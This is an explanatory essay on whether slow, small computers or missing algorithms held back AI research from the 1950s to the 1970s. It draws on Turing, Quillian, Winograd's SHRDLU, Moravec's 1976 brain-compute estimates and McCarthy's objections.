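# Was computing power what held back early artificial intelligence?

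## What were the early machines like, and which failures are blamed on them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make computers do things that people would call intelligent in a human. The field took shape in the mid-1950s, and until about 2010 its leaders repeatedly promised more than they delivered. The reason is still disputed. According to the hardware explanation, early AI failed mainly because computers were too slow and too small. The rival explanation is that researchers lacked the right algorithms, the procedures that programs follow.

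Early AI fell short of its pioneers' forecasts. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, expected machines "in the visible future" to handle the whole range of problems that human minds had taken on. The New York Review of Books quoted that passage against them a quarter of a century later. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation, and that Simon gave 1985 as the date by which machines could do any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The period looks better by a milder standard. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, treats those two decades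 as a run of successes, at a time when "solving tiny problems was an enormous achievement".

### Memory and speed

Computing power is the number of operations a machine performs per second. For older computers, the usual rough measure is MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. For numerical work, people count FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Memory is how much data a machine can hold ready for immediate use. It is measured in bits, each a single 0 or 1, or in bytes of eight bits. Many of the larger early machines handled bits in "words" of 36.

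A slow machine delays a program's results, but a machine with too little memory cannot run the program at all unless the programmer keeps part of it in slower storage and loads it piece by piece. Memory became a limit before speed did. ENIAC, the American machine of the 1940s, could hold only twenty numbers in its internal store, and Wilkes (1968), who built early computers himself, recalled that its designers saw storage as the main problem.

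Computers had improved by the time AI had a name, but they were still limited. The IBM 7090, a large transistor computer of 1959, had 32,768 words of main memory. The Georgetown program, an early system for translating between languages, ran on a 7090. *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (Kay, 1973) describes how the program kept information on several magnetic tapes to free main memory for other operations. The Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, from the late 1960s, became the standard machine in American AI laboratories. Its first processor was called the KA. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) credits the PDP-10 with roughly one instruction per microsecond and 2^18 (262,144) memory locations. That speed is about 1 MIPS, a round and rather generous figure. The Cray-1 of 1976 was a supercomputer for heavy scientific calculation. AI laboratories did not ordinarily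 have one, so it represents the upper limit for the period here.

| Machine | Date | Main memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 32,768 words (about 147,000 bytes) | about 230,000 additions per second |
| PDP-10 (KA) | late 1960s | up to 262,144 words (about 1.2 million bytes) | up to about 1 MIPS |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | about 8 million bytes | up to 160 million FLOP per second |
| Ordinary laptop | present day | about 16 billion bytes | a few trillion FLOP per second, using its graphics processor |

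The speeds are in different units and mostly describe best cases, so only the large ratios are meaningful. The laptop does over ten million times as many operations per second as the 7090 and has about a hundred thousand times the memory.

Neural networks need a lot of both memory and speed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a separate procedure tunes on examples. This tuning, called training, takes far more computation than running the finished network to produce an answer, so a computer can be fast enough to run a network but far too slow to train it. Suppose a simple network has 30,000 parameters, which at one word each would nearly fill the memory of a 7090. Running it once takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about a second at the 7090's rate of some 40,000 multiplications a second.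 Training it on 10,000 examples, going through the whole set a hundred times, requires a million passes, each of which takes about three times as long as a plain run. The training would therefore take about five weeks of uninterrupted machine time.

### What the founders expected

The people who started the field had considered the limits of their machines and, on the whole, were not worried. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a human in typed conversation. He thought that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no better than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from person after five minutes. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". Engineering would have to advance too, but he thought it unlikely to fall short.

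Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower end, and believed that most of the storage was used for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is half the 2 × 10^9 bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He considered a store of 10^7 bits practicable with the techniques of 1950.

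Turing allowed 10^9 bits of memory for the imitation game and called 10^7 practicable. Some seventeen years later, a full PDP-10 memory came to about 9.4 million bits, almost exactly the practicable figure and about a hundredth of the larger one. The 7090 had roughly an eighth of the PDP-10's capacity, and even the Cray-1 fell short of 10^9 bits by a factor of fifteen. Turing's figures therefore give the hardware explanation some support, because for decades nobody in AI had a main memory that met his estimate for the game, although it was an upper estimate.

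In 1950 Turing thought it was probably unnecessary to make machines any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin of safety. But he was comparing one component with one cell. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while a computer of 1950 did one thing at a time. When Moravec compared whole systems in 1976, he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of about a million. Turing sounded less sure in a 1952 discussion, where the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that one could write, in an hour or two, a routine that would analyse chess completely if left to run for thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that this time factor was the one question that would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

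In 1950, Turing was concerned about the labour of writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. (At that rate they would produce about 10^9 digits, which matches his estimate of the memory needed.) He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and teaching it. He had tried this on a small scale, without much success.

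Five years later, four researchers asked for money to hold the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The group included someone who knew the hardware, Nathaniel Rochester, who shared responsibility for the design of IBM's 701 computer. The four proposed that ten people work for two months, and hoped for a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement.

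Both texts support the view that programs, rather than machines, limited early artificial intelligence. But they are predictions, written before anyone had made a serious attempt, and their authors misjudged how hard the work would be. The later failures are better evidence.

### Quillian's twenty words

The clearest case of a researcher reaching the limits of his computer is M. Ross Quillian's program, which he developed for a doctoral thesis under Simon. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) wanted to know how people store the meanings of words in memory so that they can reason with them. His program took two English words and reported what their meanings had in common.

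A trained person looked up each word in an ordinary dictionary and rewrote the definitions by hand as small networks of points standing for concepts. Labelled links between the points showed, for example, that one thing is a kind of another or that one word modifies another. A loading program joined all the definitions into one large network. Given two words, the search program moved outward from each in turn, one link at a time, and left a tag on every point it reached. The tag recorded the starting word and the previous point. When the search from one word reached a point already tagged from the other, the program had found a connection, and it followed the tags back to recover the two paths. Another program put the paths into rough English.

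The program's searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad", because to cry is to make a sad sound and to comfort can be to make something less sad. For "plant" and "live", the program also used the definition of "food", and produced the statement that a plant gets food from the air and that a being has to take in food to stay alive. No single definition contained that statement, so Quillian reasonably counted it as a simple inference.

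Computers had very little memory. Quillian had tested the program only on networks of 50 or 60 definitions, which took up about 5,000 cells, the storage units of his programming language. According to a note to his word list, lack of space had limited each series of tests to the definitions of at most twenty words. One word can have several definitions, which probably explains why the two figures differ. His assistants had by then encoded nearly all of the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, but had not run the program on them. He wrote that this many words held considerably more information than would fit in the main memory of any computer of the day.

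A rough calculation supports him and suggests how soon things changed. If 5,000 cells held between twenty and fifty-five words, 850 words would need between about 77,000 and 212,000 cells. At one machine word per cell, that is several times more than a 7090 could hold, but it would just have fitted into the largest PDP-10, with little room for anything else.

Memory limited other programs too. *Quilian semantic network*, an entry in hopl.info's online encyclopaedia of programming languages, reproduces an account of a related "conceptual dictionary" that ran on the Q-32, a time-shared military research computer. The dictionary had 47,000 words of memory and a vocabulary of 200 to 300 words, while its builders were aiming for thousands. According to an extract on hopl.info, the vocabulary was limited because the versions of the programming language Lisp then available could for most purposes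 use only main memory.

Quillian blamed the machine only for the size of his program's vocabulary. He had originally hoped that, once a few words were in place, the computer could read the definitions of further words and build up its own memory. After two years he gave this up as much too difficult "at our present stage of knowledge". A test done at his request supported his judgment. A Harvard linguist ran seven sentences, adapted from a dictionary with deliberately simple grammar, through what was probably the best grammatical analyser then working. It found 120 possible structures for one sentence and 1,066 for another. A reader picks the right structure by knowing what the sentence is about, and no one knew how to write that down as a procedure.

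Quillian thought that a bigger memory could only help the part of his program that did work, since a search in a small network keeps running into words that have no definition yet. Terry Winograd, at MIT, argued in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) that false chains of association multiply as the stored knowledge grows, so the program would need more and more logical reasoning to weed them out. For example, a program that looks for short chains can get from "goose" to "quill" to "pen" to "ink", and with one more link to "spot", although a sentence about spotting a goose has nothing to do with ink. Nobody could find out on Quillian's machine which of them was right.

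### SHRDLU and its blocks

Winograd's own program, SHRDLU, is the most famous of the period. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it could move objects around with a simulated hand. It could follow an instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, working out what "one" and "it" referred to. It could explain why it had moved something by naming the goal of the move. After being told that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could say whether there were any on the table, and then build one.

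SHRDLU ran on a PDP-10 at MIT. With a vocabulary of 200 words and a fairly complex scene, it occupied about 80,000 words of memory and took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence. Winograd reports that the interpreters for his programming languages took about 25,000 words of memory, the grammar and general rules of meaning 22,500, the vocabulary and knowledge of blocks 16,500, and the scene itself only 2,500. About 12,000 more were working space. The total was less than a third of what a PDP-10 could address, but the machine was time-shared, so other people's programs needed memory too.

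SHRDLU knew only about blocks on a table, and nobody managed to enlarge it into a program that could talk about the world at large. Winograd, who wrote the program, thought the main difficulty in widening its scope was how to organise the knowledge, not the power of the computer. The task involved "much more than building bigger memories or more efficient lookup methods", he wrote. He also thought the issue in spoken conversation was "not one of more efficient hardware, but one of knowledge".

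Minsky and Papert (1971), his seniors at MIT, described the obstacle in more detail in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, a funding request to the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They observed that SHRDLU had no notion of an arch or a bridge. It could represent one block holding up several others, but not one block resting on two. A programmer could not simply add the idea, because the data structures and every rule about building assumed that each object had a single support. They said they did not yet know how hard the change would be.

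SHRDLU's limits are blamed on the computer only through general statements, such as Moravec's that weak computers were a reason for the field's disappointing progress. The argument is weak for SHRDLU in particular. At 1 MIPS, 20 seconds is 20 million instructions, which a present-day processor runs in a few thousandths of a second. On such a processor, the same program would answer at once but still be unable to build an arch. With much faster computers, Winograd might have tried a quite different approach that did not depend on writing every rule by hand, but the record of SHRDLU can't settle whether he would have.

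### Everyday knowledge

Programs failed in these particular ways because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that people bring to any conversation. Winograd's best-known example is a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. People see that "they" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second, although the grammar is identical. A program translating the sentences into French needs some knowledge of councilmen to choose correctly between a masculine and a feminine pronoun.

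According to American Heritage, nobody in the 1970s could come close to making a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Eugene Charniak, at MIT, wrote a program that answered questions about a passage from a school reader in which Janet, who wants Jack's paints, tells him that they make his picture look funny. When asked why Janet said the paints were bad, the program answered that she wanted them. To do this, it needed a good deal of information about wanting, owning and trading, supplied by hand, and the story had to be entered in a special format instead of plain English.

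Memory was certainly part of the difficulty. At Quillian's rate of storage, 50,000 words would have filled at least seventeen PDP-10s, and word meanings are only part of what a four-year-old knows. But much of that material could have gone onto slower tapes or disks, and nobody had yet collected it. Minsky and Papert thought the work to be done was finding out what the knowledge is and how to arrange it so that the relevant piece is used at the right moment. "Common sense is not magic," they wrote, and a computer must somehow be given it. Another MIT paper of the 1970s, *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, likewise called, in a section heading, for a theory of intelligence that was "Knowledge-Oriented rather than Power-Oriented".

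These people had built their careers on writing knowledge into programs by hand, and had found no easier way to add it. They could not test whether a computer could have learned the same knowledge by itself, given enough examples and computing power.

### Three claims

Someone who says that computers held AI back may mean any of the following:

- (a) A finished intelligent program could not have run on those machines.
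- (b) Researchers could not have found such a program with those machines.
- (c) More power alone would have been enough.

People conflate these claims, but they need different evidence. Claim (a) is about how much memory and how many operations the finished program needs. Claim (b) is about research, which involves trying a great many things that do not work. Quillian, for example, had built in a special rule for how his program's search should handle prepositions. His computer could run the rule, but he could not say whether it was any good, because its effect would not show until the memory was much larger. Similarly, a 7090 could run the 30,000-parameter network in a second but would need weeks to train it, and a researcher would want to train it many times.

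Claim (c) is the strongest. It would mean that the methods of the day, or obvious extensions of them, needed only faster and larger machines. Winograd's false chains of association and SHRDLU's missing arch count against it, and the mathematician James Lighthill made a more general objection in his 1973 report on British AI research. A person can reject (c) and still accept (b), holding that computing power was necessary for finding the right methods but could not replace them.

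The usual reply to the hardware explanation, the slow-program argument, is that a correct program would still have worked on a slow machine, only slowly, and people would have valued it. No such program appeared, so researchers lacked the right program rather than enough speed.

This argument applies most directly to (a), where it is stronger for speed than for memory, since a program that does not fit in memory may not run at all. It is much weaker against (b). If researchers needed fast machines to discover the right program, they would not have found it on slow ones, which is what happened.

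## Why did Moravec think computers were a million times too weak, and why did McCarthy disagree?

Hans Moravec and John McCarthy set out their opposing views within three weeks of each other in May 1976. McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, led AI research at Stanford University. Moravec was his doctoral student and was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera. In an essay dated 12 May, Moravec explained why he estimated that computers were a million times too weak. McCarthy replied with barely a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in which he rejected most of the argument but conceded one important part.

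Moravec began with animals. An octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a bowl to get at the lobster inside, even though its last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra. He reasoned that if blind evolution had produced intelligence more than once, engineers should be able to build it too. The cleverest animals all had large nervous systems of about a hundred billion neurons (nerve cells), compared with about a million in a bee. McCarthy answered that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, so the fact that animals think with nerve cells is no reason to build machines that way. But Moravec mainly needed the animals to estimate how much computing a brain does.

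### The estimate from vision

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and physiologists knew roughly what it does. Small groups of its cells detect edges, curves and movement, each group in its own patch of the image. Moravec's unit of work was one such simple operation applied across a whole picture, and he asked how many of these human sight performs per second.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each picture as a million points. The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eye, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one operation, so he supposed it applies a thousand operations to each picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.

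Moravec chose for the computer a comparable operation, which subtracts from each point the average brightness of its surroundings. A tightly written program on the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture has about 16 times as many points, so it would take 160 seconds, if it fit in the machine's memory. The PDP-10 was thus too slow by a factor of 1.6 million (10,000 × 160). Moravec then cut this figure by roughly a factor of ten, because a general-purpose computer can skip the parts of a picture where an operation is not needed. Rounding down, he estimated that matching human sight would take 100,000 PDP-10s.

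The figure for the retina rests on observation, but the factor of a thousand for the cortex is a guess. It assumes that the deeper layers compute as intensively as the retina, that all of this work is needed for seeing, and that a program would have to do it in much the same way. The estimate also depends on how the computer is used. Moravec said that programs in interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, while rewiring the components of PDP-10s for this one task would require far fewer. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revised version of the essay, added that a single machine's components might be enough. Much of the gap therefore comes from comparing a brain wired for seeing with a general-purpose computer.

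Part of the argument holds even if the guess about the cortex is badly wrong. Ten pictures a second, each with a million points, come to ten million points a second. The PDP-10 carried out only about a million instructions a second, so no program could have read every point even once. Human sight at full speed and detail was out of reach on that machine, whatever the method.

### The estimate from changes of state

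Moravec's second estimate covers the whole brain. He wanted a measure of computing that did not depend on the task, and reasoned that a thing which computes a great deal keeps changing in ways that are hard to predict, whereas a rock does not. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states, and each move takes t seconds, he defined its compute power as

log₂(N) / t bits per second.

A PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions in one microsecond, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. This figure is too high, because many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered. Moravec corrected for that and got 8.5 million bits per second, which he rounded up to 10 million as the machine's limit.

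Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change once a millisecond. The brain could then move to any of 2 to the power of 40 billion states each millisecond, which gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 trillion bits per second. That is four million times the computer's 10 million, a gap he called about a million.

Moravec listed his assumptions and admitted that they were open to attack. He assumed that the brain computes with neurons and their connections rather than some more compact chemical code, that it uses its neurons reasonably efficiently, and that a neuron is simple enough for one on-off variable to describe it. His measure is a bigger problem. It counts all possible changes, whether or not they are useful, so a random digit generator would score very well. It also treats the computer and the brain differently, because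 Moravec marked the computer down for instructions that led to the same result but let every neuron change independently of the others. He calculated that the PDP-10's components, if someone could rewire them freely, would reach 10^12 bits per second, which is only one-fortieth of his figure for the brain.

The two estimates are close, but both assume that nervous tissue wastes very little. If it wastes a lot, both are too high even though they agree.

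Working researchers had much less than the machine's full power. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of it, that a moderately efficient high-level language reduced this by another factor of ten, and that an interpreter could bring it down to 10,000 bits per second. In the 1978 version, he plotted machines and animals on one chart, with the Cray supercomputer about level with a bee. He put a living sponge at roughly 100,000 bits per second, more than a Stanford researcher could get when running interpreted Lisp on a busy afternoon.

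### The aircraft analogy

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He argued that flying is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the attempts at human-powered flight in Moravec's own day. With enough power, he said, even a roofing shingle will fly. He thought engineers do best to refine the aerodynamics after gaining some experience with bad aeroplanes.

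In the same way, he wrote, there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but the machines were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for solutions that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. With more power, they could have tried competing schemes, compared the results and improved the better ones.

The analogy contains two arguments. The first is that power makes experiments possible and experiments lead to good designs, so researchers could not have *found* an intelligent program on the machines they had. This is plausible. The second is Moravec's slogan that with enough power anything will fly, which comes close to saying that power is enough by itself. The analogy fails here because an aircraft designer with a stronger engine knows it has to lift a certain weight, while a researcher given a computer a million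 times faster in 1976 still had to decide what to run on it. For a task like understanding a children's story, nobody had a procedure that needed only a faster computer to work.

Moravec also tried to explain why so few people mentioned a shortage he found obvious. In the early days, he said, many had suspected that the machines were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, but the results were still "embarrassingly sparse", and the field had "swept under the rug" the possibility that its machines were vastly inadequate. He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and a fear that admitting the shortage would make AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also blamed snobbery, because he thought many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical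 physics, where one first finds the laws, and looked down on the idea that the problem was engineering and scale.

He offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and some of the silence has a simpler explanation. McCarthy seems to have believed that the problem was programs rather than machines. He had already said so in the Dartmouth proposal, and he was still saying so in private notes to a student in 1976 and in print in 2007. Moravec's later account is milder. When the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, pressed him on who had access to fast machines, Moravec gave the disbelief of McCarthy and others as a minor reason why AI had so little computing power. The major reason, he said, was that the field could never afford a supercomputer.

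### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence, or human-level vision, even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

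McCarthy denied both that an intelligent program would need a faster machine to run on and that a faster machine would be enough. His brief concession is important because it left open whether researchers needed faster machines to find the program in reasonable time, which is the best-supported part of Moravec's case.

McCarthy's doubt about the billionfold increase was sound for programs like SHRDLU, whose missing arch had nothing to do with speed. His confidence in existing machines had much less support, because he gave no estimate of how many operations an intelligent program would need. Moravec had shown his calculations, so anyone could check them and dispute the part about the cortex.

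McCarthy called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and he was right. Moravec's essay does not describe one. Newman's exhaustive routine could solve chess in principle, but even a computer a million times faster would have needed thousands of years to finish it. Moravec's best candidate for a problem with such a solution was vision, his own subject, and McCarthy used arithmetic to answer it.

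### One picture in forty-four hours

If human sight applies a thousand simple operations to each picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds for each operation, then a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture completely. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer PDP-10 model about five times as fast, would take a little under nine hours. So by the slow-program argument, if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single photograph.

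Moravec's argument was even weaker than this, because McCarthy's figure leaves out the reduction that Moravec himself had allowed for skipping parts of the picture. He had reduced the figure by a factor of 16, from 1.6 million to 100,000, and McCarthy thought the factor should be larger. With the factor of 16 included, one picture takes under three hours on the older machine and about half an hour on the KL-10.

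The PDP-10's limited memory doesn't support the argument either. At eight bits a point, a million-point picture would nearly have filled the machine's main memory, so the program would have had to keep its pictures on disk. Moravec gave the speed of his laboratory's disk channel as 6.4 million bits per second. At that speed, reading and writing the picture once for each of a thousand operations would add only about 2,500 seconds to the 160,000.

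Nobody demonstrated that a computer could understand one photograph because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, or what the last of them should produce. Physiologists had worked out only the first few stages of vision. McCarthy is entirely right on this point, because lack of speed was not what prevented the demonstration.

The 1978 version of Moravec's essay has a passage, missing from the May 1976 text, that reads like an answer to McCarthy, although it does not name him. In it, Moravec described his own vehicle program, which followed objects from one picture to the next and judged their distance from how far they appeared to shift. He had written it to compute no more than it had to, but it still took several minutes per picture. Testing a change often meant processing tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor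 of 10 or 100, turning hours into days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try them. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which needed very little extra programming and which he was almost certain would help.

The same reasoning applies to McCarthy's photograph. A test on thirty pictures would have tied up the older PDP-10 for about eight weeks and the KL-10 for eleven days. Even with Moravec's saving, the KL-10 would have needed about 17 hours with nobody else in the laboratory using it. A researcher who doesn't know which operations to apply has to run many such tests.

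So the machine could run a finished vision program once, but it was too slow for Moravec to work out what that program should be. His evidence is only one man's account of one project, and he had not yet been able to check that the improvements he wanted would work. But the evidence is specific, and McCarthy doesn't answer it in his notes.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 1976 Moravec expected the gap to close in about ten years. The LSI-11, a small computer built from a few chips, was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 and cost about $1,000 with extra memory when bought in bulk. He estimated that a million LSI-11s would match a human being, and a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years, because microprocessors were about to go into cars and washing machines, and then by the usual factor of ten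 in the five years after that. By about 1986, a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a million LSI-11s. He also sketched a network through which they could all exchange messages.

Computers improved much more slowly than Moravec had expected. Supercomputers in 1990 did about a billion calculations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). That was a thousandth of what he had expected a million dollars to buy in 1986. The largest machines of 1998 did a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, so they passed his 1976 target for speed twelve years late and at many times the price.

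By then he had also raised his estimate of the computing power needed. He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He predicted that machines this powerful, costing about $1,000, would arrive in the 2020s.

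Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. This agrees with his estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible but could not measure.

Others got much higher figures. Anders Sandberg, commenting in the same exchange as Hanson, objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and so a poor sample of the brain. He made a rough estimate from the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, an article on how much computing power would match a brain, multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the firing rate, then reduced the result because the brain doesn't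 run at full capacity.

| Estimate | What it covers | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, from vision | human sight | about 10^11 |
| Moravec, 1976, from changes of state | whole brain | about 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1998 | whole brain | about 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | cortex | about 10^16 |
| Foresight Institute | whole brain, neuron by neuron | about 10^16 |

(The 1976 rows count a PDP-10 as 1 MIPS.) The estimates for the whole brain differ by a factor of ten thousand, so the "million" was not a measurement. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec assumed in 1998, an error by a factor of 100 shifts the forecast date by only about seven years.

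Moravec's 1998 forecast was fairly accurate about speed. The Foresight article reported that by 2009 graphics chips already delivered a couple of trillion FLOP per second for about $500, sooner than its author had expected. Fifty of them, for about $25,000, would have reached Moravec's figure on paper. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, has a rated peak of about 83 trillion FLOP per second. That is close to what Moravec predicted, although a graphics chip's arithmetic is not equivalent to general-purpose instructions.

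Moravec's forecast for memory was wrong. He expected computers to continue having about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they had since the 1940s, and he believed brains have about the same ratio. The RTX 4090 has 24 billion bytes of memory, about one four-thousandth of the 100 trillion he thought a brain needs.

### Fast enough thirty years ago

McCarthy did not change his mind. Replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in McCarthy and Sawyer's *THE REALITY CLUB* (2002), he wrote that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances and might take five years or five hundred, and he listed Moravec among the cheerleaders. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) said that neither the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed nor bigger neural nets would be enough. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier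 (1977, the time of the KL-10) had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". According to the Foresight article, Minsky likewise kept insisting that the computers of about 2007 were powerful enough for AI.

The answer about neural nets looks much less convincing now, because the language models of the 2020s are bigger neural nets trained on enormously faster machines, although they also rely on methods nobody had in 2004.

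McCarthy's opinion about the computers of 1977 is harder to test. He held that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms involved. Chess programs, for example, played at grandmaster level by examining far more positions than a human does, and he expected that better understanding would one day allow equally good programs that computed far less. This may be true, but under his rule a success that needed a huge computer is no more evidence for the importance of hardware than a failure is. Only an intelligent program running on a 1977 machine could prove him right, and no one has written one.

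Hanson found a gap in Moravec's evidence. The fields in which progress had kept pace with computer speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Progress in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in thinking that they could skim intelligence off the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most of it was unconscious and needed both enormous computation and enormous stores of knowledge.

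Hanson also asked why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers, if computing power set the pace. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have machines with human-level computing power in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then. So he too believed that hardware was only part of what was missing.

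Moravec set out the remaining disagreement most clearly in a later essay, *ripples and puddles*. He wrote that the belief that existing hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Copying the brain neuron by neuron, he argued, would require an enormous computer but little insight, given a good model of a neuron and a wiring diagram. Programmers who reproduced only what larger parts of the brain accomplish could use a smaller computer, but would have to discover much cleverer methods. Moravec allowed that, with clever enough methods, programs with humanlike intelligence might run on existing machines, as McCarthy had always said. But finding those programs might take lifetimes of work by geniuses, or be beyond human ability.

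## Would a slow machine that could hold a real conversation have been valued?

McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s could have run an intelligent program, and Moravec eventually allowed that this might be so. If it is, anyone who had the program could have shown it working, however long it took to answer. The slow-program argument builds on this thought:

1. If early AI had lacked only speed, researchers would have had a correct program that ran slowly.
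2. People would have noticed a program that could hold a real conversation, even a slow one, and would have valued it.
3. No such program appeared.
4. Early AI therefore lacked more than speed.

Everyone agrees that no program of the period could hold a real conversation. Several slow programs from that time help to show whether people would have valued one that could. The opening premise is harder to judge, because it requires both that a correct program could have run on the old machines and that somebody would have written it.

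The argument has no well-known author, and people have usually put forward only parts of it. On an internet mailing list, Mike Linksvayer asked why an intelligent program on "glacially slow hardware" couldn't just be very slow. Billy Brown replied that it could, given enough storage, but that a human-level program running a million times slower than a person would be useless. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, disagreed, saying it would be very useful because its owners would know they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could ask IBM or another funder for more computers, or wait for next year's, while the program slowly rewrote its own code. All three were talking about the computers of 2000, and none drew any conclusion about earlier decades.

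### How long a reply would take

Suppose a program takes ten seconds for each reply on a computer fast enough for it. On slower computers, it would take much longer.

| How many times slower the computer is | One reply | A conversation of 30 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fast enough) | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 3.5 days |
| 1 million | 116 days | 9.5 years |
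| 1 billion | 317 years | 9,500 years |

A reply every three hours would be tolerable, since people have played chess by post with far longer waits between moves. With a machine a million times too slow, a laboratory would get three replies a year. Three good replies might still cause a sensation, but the laboratory would have to give up a whole computer for months in the hope that the program worked. With a machine a billion times too slow, the first reply would take about 300 years.

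The argument therefore depends on how large the gap was, which McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about. In 1976 Moravec estimated it at a factor of about a million. In 1998 he put the brain at 100 million times the speed of a PDP-10, which would mean 32 years per reply. McCarthy expected a well-designed program to need far less computation than a brain, and if he was right there may have been no gap at all. The slow-program argument works against the hardware explanation only if the gap was fairly small, which Moravec would not have accepted.

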